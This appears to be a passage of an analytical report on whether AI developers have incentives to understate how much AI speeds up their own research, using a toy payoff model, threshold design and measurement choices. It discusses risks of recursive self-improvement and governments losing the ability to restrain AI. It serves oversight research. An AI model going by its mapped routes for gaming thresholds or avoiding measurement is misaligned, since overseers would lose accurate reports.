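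The design of the rule also affects which figure a developer would want to understate. The proposed wait starts when a company has a significantly more capable model, whatever acceleration it has reported, so a developer hoping to avoid the wait would have to play down the model's abilities. But an agency deciding whether to extend the wait from 60 days to a year would presumably want to know how fast research was accelerating, which would give the developer a reason to report a low number. The last of Amodei's five elements would create a similar incentive, because it would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

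Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which could apply regardless of what a developer said about its acceleration. GovAI's September paper and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, have also discussed slowing the pace, so developers have reason to expect the idea to outlast one executive's essays. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish its own policy framework on the subject by January 15, 2027.

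Amodei also wants any federal law to leave states free to go further, and opposes shielding companies from liability just because they have complied with it. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Congress followed this advice, a developer would face the new federal duties on top of state laws and lawsuits. Whether Congress will do so is uncertain. By Parekh's account, the heads of several rival companies endorsed the September proposals within hours, while Washington dismissed the danger as a hoax.

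### Which consequences are binding?

The binding duties of December 2026 mostly concern honesty and disclosure, and they apply whether a developer's acceleration is 1.2 or 3. The measures tied specifically to crossing a research threshold are still voluntary, including Anthropic's reviews, OpenAI's halt and DeepMind's security levels. Breaking these commitments could damage a company's reputation, and might be unlawful if the company had included them in a framework that it must follow by law. But a company can also revise them, as Anthropic has done repeatedly.

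The most serious consequences are expected rather than current, since waiting periods, government power to stop a training run and longer delays for faster research are all still proposals. Public pressure already exists, but it doesn't depend on any formal threshold. Hiscott and Hendrycks write that, the day before Anthropic's share offering, campaigners published a statement about the risks the company was taking, and that more than 1,000 people have now signed it.

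The political cost hypothesis can apply before a law is in force. The American cable companies seem to have understated their profits while Congress was still debating whether to regulate them. If AI developers are understating their acceleration now, the most likely political reason is similar. Reporting a high figure has few consequences for them under today's rules, but it could help persuade legislators to pass stricter ones.

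## When would an AI developer gain by under-reporting?

A developer that understates its research acceleration may postpone its own duties and weaken the case for new laws. It also looks less impressive to investors and recruits, and someone may discover the understatement. Whether the developer gains overall depends on the size of these benefits and drawbacks, so it helps to list them before looking at any developer's figures.

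### Where the accounting argument fits

The premise that information is hard to obtain and use fits AI research at least as well as it fitted oil companies. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*), and few voters or legislators will read that much. Even those who do can't see everything that matters. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic does not plan to release an internal model that appears to be more powerful than its best product. Outsiders need the company's permission to test that model, which they would not need if it were on sale.

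Profit is a visible political signal partly because companies calculate it by roughly the same rules. Companies have no common rules for measuring acceleration, and most people would not know what to make of a figure of 1.8. But if a company has set a threshold for acceleration, a legislator can easily say that the company has exceeded its own threshold, even if the legislator couldn't explain how anyone measures acceleration.

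AI developers and highly profitable companies fear somewhat different government responses. A high profit suggests that a company is overcharging its customers, and politicians usually respond with a tax or a price control. High acceleration suggests that AI may soon advance faster than people can make it safe, and the proposed responses include delaying the research itself, which could hurt a developer far more than a tax would. Officials also have a stronger reason to check a reported acceleration figure than a reported profit, and if they do, a low figure would give the developer less protection.

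### Where it breaks down

A listed company's auditor can demand bank records and refuse to approve the accounts, but nobody has that power over an AI developer's acceleration estimate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including trends in their pace of progress, but all four took part voluntarily. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the evidence presented inadequate to establish this. METR could only publish its opinion. Anthropic's policy provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether its judgements were right.

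The lack of an audit makes exaggeration cheaper as well as understatement, so it doesn't favour either direction.

Profit that a company leaves out of one year's accounts shows up in a later year's, but a developer that understates its acceleration never has to report the difference. The extra research progress still leaves evidence, however. In the worked example in Anthropic's policy, ordinary progress gives a ninefold gain each year. At that rate, an acceleration of 1.8 would give a yearly gain of 9^1.8, or about 52-fold, and an acceleration of 2.1 would give about 101-fold. A developer that reported 1.8 while advancing at 2.1 would therefore be about twice as far ahead after one year as its report implied. Outsiders might notice this if the developer released its best models, though they would struggle to tell whether AI or extra computing power had caused the difference.

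The accounting argument applies least well where developers impose the consequences on themselves. An oil company can't amend antitrust law. The closest parallel in accounting is a loan condition, which a borrower also accepts voluntarily but can't relax without the lender's consent. Anthropic can relax its own duties with only its board's approval, after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A developer that finds a duty too burdensome can therefore change the duty instead of understating the figure.

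### A simple model of the choice

The following model shows how these incentives combine. The numbers are invented because nobody has estimated the real ones. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) analyses a related problem in which AI providers know more about their systems than the regulator does. The regulator in that paper evaluates the systems from samples, whereas in the model below nobody checks the developer's figure before publication.

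Let *a* be the developer's own best estimate of its acceleration, *r* the figure it reports and *T* the threshold. Its payoff is

b·r − k(a − r)² − C, where it pays C only if r ≥ T

The first term is what the developer gains from investors and recruits by reporting a high figure. The second is the penalty for distorting the figure, which includes the risk of leaks and lawsuits. Because the gap is squared, the penalty is much larger for one large distortion than for several small ones. C is everything the developer expects to lose by reporting that it has reached the threshold.

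Suppose first that there is no threshold. Raising *r* a little earns b per unit and adds 2k(r − a) per unit in distortion costs. The two balance at

r = a + b/(2k)

so the developer always exaggerates by b/(2k). It publishes this preferred figure whenever the figure falls below T, which means whenever *a* is less than T − b/(2k).

For a higher estimate, the developer must choose between publishing its preferred figure and paying C, or stopping just below T. The payoff before subtracting C falls by k times the square of the distance from the preferred figure, so stopping just below T is worthwhile if

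k(a + b/(2k) − T)² < C

which rearranges to

a < T + √(C/k) − b/(2k)

The developer therefore reports just below the threshold when its estimate lies between T − b/(2k) and T + √(C/k) − b/(2k).

In this example, T = 2, k = 400, b = 80 and C = 100, with payoffs in millions of dollars. The usual exaggeration is 80/800, or 0.1, and √(100/400) is 0.5. The developer reports every estimate from 1.9 to 2.4 as just below 2 and overstates all others by 0.1. The table compares its options.

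| Best estimate | Best report below 2 | Payoff | Best report of 2 or more | Payoff | Error in the chosen report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.9 | 148 | 2.0 | 44 | +0.1 |
| 1.95 | Just below 2 | 159 | 2.05 | 60 | About +0.05 |
| 2.1 | Just below 2 | 156 | 2.2 | 72 | About −0.1 |
| 2.3 | Just below 2 | 124 | 2.4 | 88 | About −0.3 |
| 2.5 | Just below 2 | 60 | 2.6 | 104 | +0.1 |

The developer understates only when its estimate is between 2 and 2.4. From 1.9 to 2 it still exaggerates, but by less than it would like. Above 2.4 it would have to distort the figure so much that it prefers to accept crossing the threshold, and it then exaggerates again because it no longer has a reason to hold back.

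The same motives can therefore lead a developer to exaggerate some figures and understate others. If its research sped up steadily, its published acceleration figures would run slightly high, stall just below 2 and then jump to about 2.5. Evidence that a developer overstates its productivity does not show that it would overstate its acceleration near a threshold. For example, Anthropic warned in June that its figure for code output almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, but code output doesn't trigger any duties.

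In the model, the whole political cost arises when the reported figure crosses a single threshold. Politicians may instead worry gradually more as the figure rises, as the original political cost hypothesis assumed they do when profits rise. If each extra unit of reported acceleration adds c to the developer's political cost, its preferred figure becomes a + (b − c)/(2k). The developer would then understate every estimate by 0.05 if c were 120, and overstate it by 0.05 if c were 40. In either case, its reports would not cluster just below any particular number.

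### Rewriting the threshold

An AI developer can write a favourable rule itself, whereas the companies that Watts and Zimmerman studied had to lobby an outside body for a favourable accounting rule. Suppose that raising the threshold costs the developer $30 million in effort and criticism, and that it can then publish its preferred figure without crossing the new threshold.

If its estimate were 2.3, the developer would rewrite the threshold, publish 2.4 and earn $188 million, or $158 million after paying for the rewrite. Reporting just below 2 would earn only $124 million. If its estimate were 2.1, a rewrite would earn $142 million and a low report $156 million. The developer would therefore understate estimates between 2 and about 2.17 and rewrite the threshold for anything higher. It would never report a crossing, because that would lose it $100 million, which is more than a rewrite costs.

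An accurate figure therefore doesn't rule out the influence of political costs, since they may have affected the threshold. But outsiders can spot a rewritten threshold much more easily than an under-reported figure. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy by the date it takes effect and to record what changed, so outsiders can dispute the new wording in a way they can't dispute a private estimate.

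Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and other leading developers to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it is technically below the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about which models to release seem good so far, but wants developers to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because people rushing towards a release will find rationalisations. Mowshowitz would still let developers loosen a rule on good evidence, but would require much stronger evidence when a crossing is pending.

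A developer could also have honest reasons for rewriting the threshold. The August risk report, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, describes the doubling as a potential early warning. Anthropic is most concerned about a gain of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. Starting from the ninefold gain in the policy's example, that would take an acceleration of roughly 3 to 10. Managers who believe this could sincerely think that 2.1 is no emergency and that the threshold was badly drawn.

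The timing of a threshold change helps somewhat in judging the developer's motive. A developer has less to gain if it changes its threshold long before it is close to crossing it. Anthropic revised its threshold in July, a week before the cut-off for its next assessment. Its managers presumably already had a rough idea of the result, so outsiders have to judge their stated reason on its merits.

### Choosing not to measure

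A developer can also avoid reporting that a model has crossed a threshold by not finding out whether it has. Anthropic's threshold counts as crossed if the company *determines* that it has been met, and outside review is compulsory if the company *concludes* that a model has crossed it. If the company never reached a conclusion, the review would not be required.

Suppose the developer in the example has a best guess of 2.0, and a careful study would move it to either 1.7 or 2.3 with equal probability. Without the study, the developer reports just below 2, with almost no distortion, and earns about $160 million. With the study, it earns either $140 million or $124 million, for an average of $132 million. Even if the study is free, it makes the developer about $28 million worse off.

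A developer with a best guess of 2.4 has the opposite incentive. It earns 96 without a study. If a study would move its estimate to 2.1 or 2.7, it could expect to earn 156 or 120, an average of 138. It would therefore be willing to pay for a study that might bring its estimate back near the threshold. So a developer is most likely to be reluctant to measure when its best guess is very close to the threshold.

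Careful studies also take up researchers' time, which is an innocent reason to do fewer of them. And Anthropic has kept looking for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says the material the company shared included results from its internal monitoring for them. In its policy, Anthropic also promises significant effort to investigate the case that its models are dangerous.

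### Staff who disagree

In the model, a developer has one best estimate, but people within a company have different views. Suppose five senior researchers put the company's acceleration at 1.5, 1.8, 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0. The median is 1.9 and the mean is 2.1. A manager could choose the median because it gives less weight to an extreme guess, which is a sound statistical reason, or because it falls below 2. In either case, the company would publish the same figure without anyone lying.

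Honest disagreement about how much AI speeds up research makes distortion easier, because managers can pick any figure within the range of estimates at little risk. It also makes understatement harder to define, because the company may have no best estimate to compare the published figure with.

On the other hand, staff who believe the true figure is higher can object. Anthropic's policy requires it to share each full risk report with at least 200 employees, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The company has also promised not to impose agreements that stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Until July it had to share the full report with all staff who had regular clearance, but it narrowed the requirement because some of the evidence was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Fewer people can now spot a distorted figure, though it would still be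 hard to keep 200 people quiet.

### Managers who want the safeguards

Some managers may see the consequences of a crossing as a benefit. In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, Scientific American reported. If managers valued a reported crossing at $16 million instead of expecting to lose $100 million from it, they would have an incentive to over-report near the threshold. A developer with an estimate between 1.7 and 1.9 would report exactly 2, because the benefit would outweigh the extra distortion.

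A developer can want rules for the whole industry without wanting to be the only one that follows them. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown would require agreement among several well-resourced labs in multiple countries. A developer with that view might publicise high figures for AI research acceleration to persuade governments to act, but be reluctant to trigger duties that apply only to itself.

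In June, Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was warning about self-improving AI just as it prepared to sell shares to the public. High figures for research acceleration would have made the warning more convincing and the company look more valuable. At that time, Anthropic's wishes for regulation and investment both gave it reasons to exaggerate, at least for figures not tied to a threshold.

### Costs that fall on every developer

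So far C has been a cost to one developer, but a new law would impose costs on all of them. Suppose there are five developers, a law would cost each of them $1 billion, and one declared crossing makes the law 10 percentage points more likely. The developer that declares the crossing expects to lose $100 million, which is the C in the example, and so does each of the other four.

A developer that cares only about its own losses understates estimates up to 2.4. If the five could coordinate, they would count the whole $500 million and understate estimates up to about 3.0. Each developer would therefore like the others to report lower figures than they would choose alone.

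The incentive to under-report weakens once another developer has declared a crossing. If a second declaration makes the law only 2 percentage points more likely, C falls to $20 million and the second developer understates only up to about 2.12. Anthropic's announcement in November may therefore have lowered the political cost to its competitors of reporting a crossing honestly.

### Do voluntary thresholds cost enough to matter?

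A sceptic can reply that this argument overstates the importance of promises that cost very little. Anthropic had already started much of the work that its threshold requires, and it announced a crossing in November without having to stop its research. In the model, a developer understates only if C exceeds b²/(4k), which is $4 million with the numbers above. That is a small amount, but 80 may be far too low a value of b for a company worth $1.5 trillion. If investors cared ten times as much about the figure and the cost of distortion stayed the same, C would have to exceed $400 million. A few security projects and a critical outside review would probably cost less than that, so we should expect exaggeration.

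This is a good objection if declaring a crossing triggers only the developer's own promises. But it may also prompt binding law. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have already drawn on developers' voluntary policies, so a voluntary threshold may later become a legal one. If a law would cost a developer $20 billion, and declaring a crossing made that law 5 percentage points more likely, the expected cost of declaring would be $1 billion. That is more than enough to make understatement worthwhile, even with the higher value of b.

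The answer depends on whether a developer's declaration changes what governments do. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that they should act before AI systems can automate AI research. It recommends requiring developers to report their systems' capabilities, especially in automating research. But it concedes that officials can't easily tell from benchmark results how much risk a system poses. Until they can, a developer's statement that it has crossed a threshold will be one of the clearest signals they have.

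But governments can act without such a signal. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the department cited undefined national security concerns. Anthropic had not declared that it had crossed its research threshold, and a lower acceleration figure would not obviously have prevented the order.

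Fear of binding law is a more plausible motive for a developer that opposes regulation than for Anthropic, whose chief executive has asked Congress to limit the pace of self-improvement. Anthropic has more reason to fear consequences that would affect it alone, such as public pressure to pause while its competitors continue.

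## How much can the choice of measure change the reported figure?

A developer that wanted to publish a lower acceleration figure could usually get one without fabricating it. It has to decide what to measure, which period to compare against, which models to measure it on, how much of the change to credit to AI, whom to ask, when to measure and how to round. Most of these decisions have more than one reasonable answer, and several can determine whether the figure is above or below 2.

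### What to measure

Anthropic's staff were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa tried to work out what this meant for research. The simplest version of the calculation treats research as a product of coding and everything else, each weighted by the share of time it used to take:

uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding)

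If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. That share is a guess, and the uplift would be 1.9 if it were 30% and 4.3 if it were 70%.

The estimated uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research work, staying within about 3% of 2.8 for most plausible values. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time on it, so only an enormous speed-up in coding could have produced eight times as much, whereas a fivefold speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute and they spend more time on it. The uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, and Kwa settled on a central guess of 2.5.

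The main objections are that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. AI systems write longer code for the same job. In an early trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for the central estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to roughly 1.8 to 2.1. People also write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as one that charts all the dependencies in a project. They may also code more than they should because it has become more fun.

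Kwa finds each objection plausible but doubts that they bring the uplift below 2. I put more weight on them because their effects multiply. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of what remains after correcting for length is nearly worthless, useful output has risen only 2.7-fold and the uplift is 1.6. But if AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, the original estimate would rise to 3.2.

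To convert uplift into the pace of research, Kwa uses weights that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing. With an uplift of 2.8, research moves 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. If better algorithms supply half of all capability gains and larger training runs supply the rest at their usual rate, overall progress is 1.4 times as fast. The same code data can therefore produce four different figures.

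| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8 |
| Researcher uplift | 2.8 |
| Pace of research | 1.8 |
| Pace of overall capability progress | 1.4 |

Only the last can be compared with a threshold for overall progress. Kwa says this difference between measures is probably why Anthropic could describe itself in April as well short of a doubling while its researchers' uplift was above 2.

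### Working backwards from a doubling

Cotra made the calculation in the opposite direction in November, starting from METR's finding that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled. Her steps from a doubling of progress to a threefold pace of algorithmic progress, and from there to a ninefold increase in labour, can be written as one formula. If *a* is the overall acceleration, and algorithms and training compute normally contribute equally, then

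labour uplift = (2a − 1)²

The formula gives labour and experimental computing equal weight and assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration. Cotra's final figure of about 10 also allows for new ideas becoming harder to find. Before AI, hiring and extra computing power made up for this. The number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to keep progress at the new pace.

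Cotra uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including reading and talking. A company with ten times the staff would get much less done than that, because people have to coordinate.

Because the formula squares its input, a small difference in estimated acceleration greatly changes the implied uplift. Before the adjustment for harder ideas, an acceleration of 2 implies an uplift of 9, 1.7 implies 5.8, and 1.4 implies 3.2.

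Cotra's 10 and Kwa's 2.5 are less contradictory than they look. Kwa counted only the help from coding tools, and the code figures came from the spring, when they were still rising quickly. The two researchers also define a doubling differently. Kwa estimates that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the pace of research, whereas Cotra asks what it would take to double the growth of capabilities as a whole. Still, both work at the same organisation and studied the same company a few months apart, and a developer could cite either figure in good faith.

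### The baseline

Suppose an index of AI capabilities rises by 10 points in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. The developer wants to know how much faster progress was in 2026.

| Comparison | Calculation | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Against 2024 | 20 / 10 | 2.0 |
| Against the average of 2024 and 2025 | 20 / 12 | 1.67 |
| Against 2025 | 20 / 14 | 1.43 |
| Against 2024, crediting AI with 80% of the increase | (10 + 0.8 × 10) / 10 | 1.8 |

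Only the first choice reaches a threshold of 2. There is a good case for it, because AI contributed least to research in 2024, and a later baseline already includes some of the effect the developer is trying to measure. But 2025 is closer to the present in staff, equipment and methods, so fewer other changes affect the comparison. An average is less affected by one unusual year.

Even when a threshold specifies the baseline, the developer may still have a choice. If the baseline is the fastest pace before AI contributed much, the developer must decide when AI began contributing much. If the developer picks early 2025, it has to use the 10 points of 2024 and has crossed the threshold, but if it picks 2026, it can use the 14 points of 2025 and is far from the threshold. Few outsiders know enough about the company's history to dispute either date.

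The merged-code figure is just as sensitive. Anthropic's output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, so the eightfold increase becomes 3.2-fold if the comparison starts in that quarter.

### Which models, and which index

An index's result also depends on which models it scores. A developer can count only its released models, which are finished products that outsiders can test, or it can include its newest internal models, which show how far research has progressed and are often used to do that research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

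When internal models are included, the figure may also depend on which version of a model is counted, because a company may have several. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index in several ways and noticed that two of the internal models had the same dates as public ones, perhaps because they were versions of the same underlying model. The internal models scored 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the current rate. That is small over a year, but a difference of one or two points at the end of a short trend can make the trend noticeably steeper.

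The figure also depends on the shape of the trend. One of dprkay's versions has a jump at Mythos, a line of Claude models larger than the earlier ones, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. If the jump came from a single large increase in model size, leaving it out of the rate is reasonable, because the company may not be able to repeat that increase. But an analyst who always treats the biggest advances as exceptions will never find much acceleration.

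The choice of index can also affect the result. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compared several possible trends on four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. A developer that relied on the fourth would have had much less acceleration to report.

### How much to credit to AI

Epoch AI attributed that acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If people invented the technique, it could speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists other explanations for a jump in Anthropic's scores. The company had been behind and may have caught up, or it may have trained an unusually large model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. METR later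 concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, which weakens the model-size explanation but leaves others, such as hiring.

Even someone who knew the effect of every cause would have to choose the order in which to count them. Suppose that hiring alone would make progress 1.25 times as fast, AI alone would make it 1.6 times as fast, and the two together would double it. AI accounts for 0.6 of the extra 1.0, or 60%, if it is counted first, and for 0.75, or 75%, if it is counted after hiring, because it then helps a larger staff. Neither order is wrong, so the acceleration due to AI could be reported as either 1.6 or 1.75.

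The highest defensible figure is the full 2.0, reported with a statement that AI was a major cause. This fits a threshold that requires only that AI plausibly explains much of the change. A developer that reports only AI's own contribution will get a lower figure, which is better for readers who want to know what AI has done. Problems arise when a company compares this lower figure with a threshold meant for the full change.

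### Whom to ask

Developers also ask their staff how much AI helps them, and those answers can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

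METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

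METR no longer trusts this design. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and the work that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

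Most of these faults make AI look less useful than it was, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models speed programmers up materially. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to what AI does now. The more lasting finding is that skilled people overestimated how much AI helped their own work by about 40 percentage points. They had less experience with the tools than Anthropic engineers have today, which may have made their judgement worse.

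The wording of the question matters almost as much. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI made their tasks 3 times faster. METR also asked in three different ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Both results can be true because a researcher may use AI to build a data display in an hour instead of a week, but gain little from it if the display wasn't very important.

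METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected their estimates, or overcorrected them. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could check the public work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of people replied to METR's emails.

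The figure also depends on how the developer summarises the answers. wunan, a LessWrong user, quotes a reaction to an Anthropic survey in which heavy users of its AI reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. METR has criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold median from a later poll. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6x.

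A developer could get a high figure by asking the staff who use AI most how much faster they work and publishing the mean, or a low one by asking managers how much more value their teams produce and publishing the median. METR recommends asking about value, and asking managers or productivity researchers, so on this point the lower figure probably comes from the better method. A developer that discounts its staff's estimates may be correcting a real bias, but it could also use the claim that staff exaggerate to justify almost any figure it wanted to publish.

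Instead of asking people, researchers can have an AI model estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its staff, and the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 main contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool. In the second quarter of 2026, they produced more on 8% of their working days than an engineer without AI could have done in 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. But Epoch AI used three AI models as judges, and on the median piece of work the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved, because the engineers would have built less without AI.

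### When to measure, and how to round

When progress is speeding up, a figure can be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Suppose that, of the 20 points gained in 2026 in the earlier example, 8 came in the first half of the year and 12 in the second. A developer measuring in July would find an annual rate of 16 points, or 1.6 times the 2024 rate. The following January, it could report 2.0 times for the whole year or 2.4 times for the latest six months. Measuring over a shorter period gives a figure closer to the current pace, but one good model can distort it, while a longer period gives a steadier figure but makes the developer later to report crossing a threshold.

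The reported figure depends on which periods are compared and how much of the increase is credited to AI. Comparing the second half of 2026 with 2024 gives 2.4. Comparing the first half of 2026 with 2025, and crediting AI with 80% of the increase, gives 1.1. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates for Anthropic varied even more, from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis.

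Rounding matters when a figure is close to a sharp threshold, though otherwise it should matter least. Brinsa reports that METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private August report implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement that it had not yet reached a factor of 2 was consistent with that indicator. Saying "about 2" would also have been consistent, and METR thought it would have been more informative.

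If the estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is 2 or more, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing. A developer could publish that probability, which would be much harder to misread than "not yet".

### Which measures leave the least discretion?

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Five come from experiments, including AI systems' scores on research tasks, comparisons of AI with human teams, and the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Two are surveys, one of staff productivity and one of AI's role in major decisions. Three come from records of daily work, such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI-generated work is defective. The other four are the organisation's research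 headcount, how it uses its computing power, the share of its research spending that goes on computing, and what it allows AI systems to do without approval.

The paper warns that companies could understate automation because they fear government intervention, which is the political cost hypothesis, though the paper does not use that name. It suggests that independent organisations corroborate the figures or collect the data themselves under standard procedures.

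Spending and headcount leave a company the least room to choose, because it already needs these records for budgets, payroll and tax. The share of research spending that goes on computing is a simple ratio:

computing cost of research / total research spending × 100

If a company spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on everything else, research computing is 80% of the total. An auditor could check both amounts against invoices and payroll. Managers would still have to decide which costs count as research, but tax definitions limit that choice.

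These figures are a poor measure of acceleration. If the same company doubled its computing bill to train a bigger model, the share would rise to 89% without AI doing any more of the research. Headcount is ambiguous too. It could fall as AI replaces researchers, but it could also rise for years beforehand, because researchers become more valuable while some of the work still requires people.

The fall in computing power needed for a given result is a more direct measure of progress. If a model needs half as much computing power as last year's to reach the same score, efficiency has doubled. But the company still has to choose the tests and may have to train extra models to get a reliable answer. The metric also doesn't separate AI's contribution from other causes. Staff surveys are easy to run and let the company ask directly about AI's contribution, but they also leave the company the most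 discretion.

The most useful measure based on ordinary records may be how a company divides its computing power between serving customers, training models and running AI systems on its own research. The company would have some discretion in sorting computing jobs into these categories, but it tracks the total closely because the bills are so large. If the share used to run AI systems on its research tripled while it reported no change in acceleration, it would have to explain the discrepancy.

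## What evidence would show understatement rather than caution, secrecy or error?

A developer can defend many different figures, so readers can infer little about its motives from a low one. A low figure has at least five possible explanations.

Managers who believe the acceleration is 2.1 might publish 1.8 because they fear the political consequences of the higher figure. Scientific caution can produce the same two numbers without any political motive, if a research team's best estimate is 2.1 but 1.8 is the highest figure it feels sure of. Such caution is understandable, since METR found that much of the hidden evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

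Commercial secrecy can lower a figure as a side effect. A developer that won't discuss its unreleased models may leave them out of the calculation, although they often show the fastest progress. A low figure may also be correct, or it may be an honest error. According to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic told investors in November that it had in the past been slow to notice large increases in its research speed.

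The table gives what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Developer's private estimate | What investors hear | As a threshold or vote approaches | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political motive | Above the published figure | A higher figure, if they value speed | The gap widens | The gap narrows when the danger passes |
| Scientific caution | Often above it | The same low figure | The gap stays about the same | The figure rises as evidence arrives |
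| Commercial secrecy | Sometimes above it | As little as the law allows | No change, unless competition changes | Details appear once they are stale |
| Honest error | Equal to it | The same mistake | Mistakes in both directions | The developer corrects itself |
| Truly low value | Equal to it | The same low figure | No gap | Outside measurements agree |

The explanations can also work together. Managers who fear the political effects of a high figure may get a lower one without anyone changing a number, just by letting their most cautious colleagues write that part of the report.

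Many findings fit more than one explanation. Gupta, Kushwaha and colleagues, in *Does firm-level political risk influence earnings management?*, found that companies facing more political risk manipulated their earnings more. They note that this fits both the political cost hypothesis and agency theory, in which managers serve themselves at shareholders' expense. A useful test must look for evidence that the rival explanations don't predict.

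### Public and private versions of one report

The most direct test is to compare the public and private versions of the same report. This requires a reviewer who can see both and is free to describe the differences. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of an early risk report. For the February 2026 report, METR had a version with five passages that the public couldn't read.

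Suppose a private version puts the acceleration at "probably just under 2, possibly above", and the public version has only "under 2". The reporting was selective, but the reviewer still doesn't know why. The editor may have feared a new law, thought "possibly above" too speculative to print, or removed it along with a nearby number that competitors could use.

Accounting researchers have faced this problem with the contracts that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies are allowed to redact terms that are commercially sensitive and that investors don't need. One way to look for other motives is to sort the redactions by subject, and *Takeover Threats and Mandatory Disclosure Avoidance* divides redacted contracts into nine categories. It finds that managers facing a takeover redacted research contracts more heavily when their firms had trade secrets,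 apparently to deter buyers who wanted the technology.

The same sorting would help with a risk report. A company clearly has good reason to hide a training method, or a test score for an unreleased model, from competitors. The sentence "we may have passed 2" is much less useful to them, although it does reveal that a doubling is achievable. Secrecy is therefore a weaker explanation for cutting that sentence than for cutting the data behind it.

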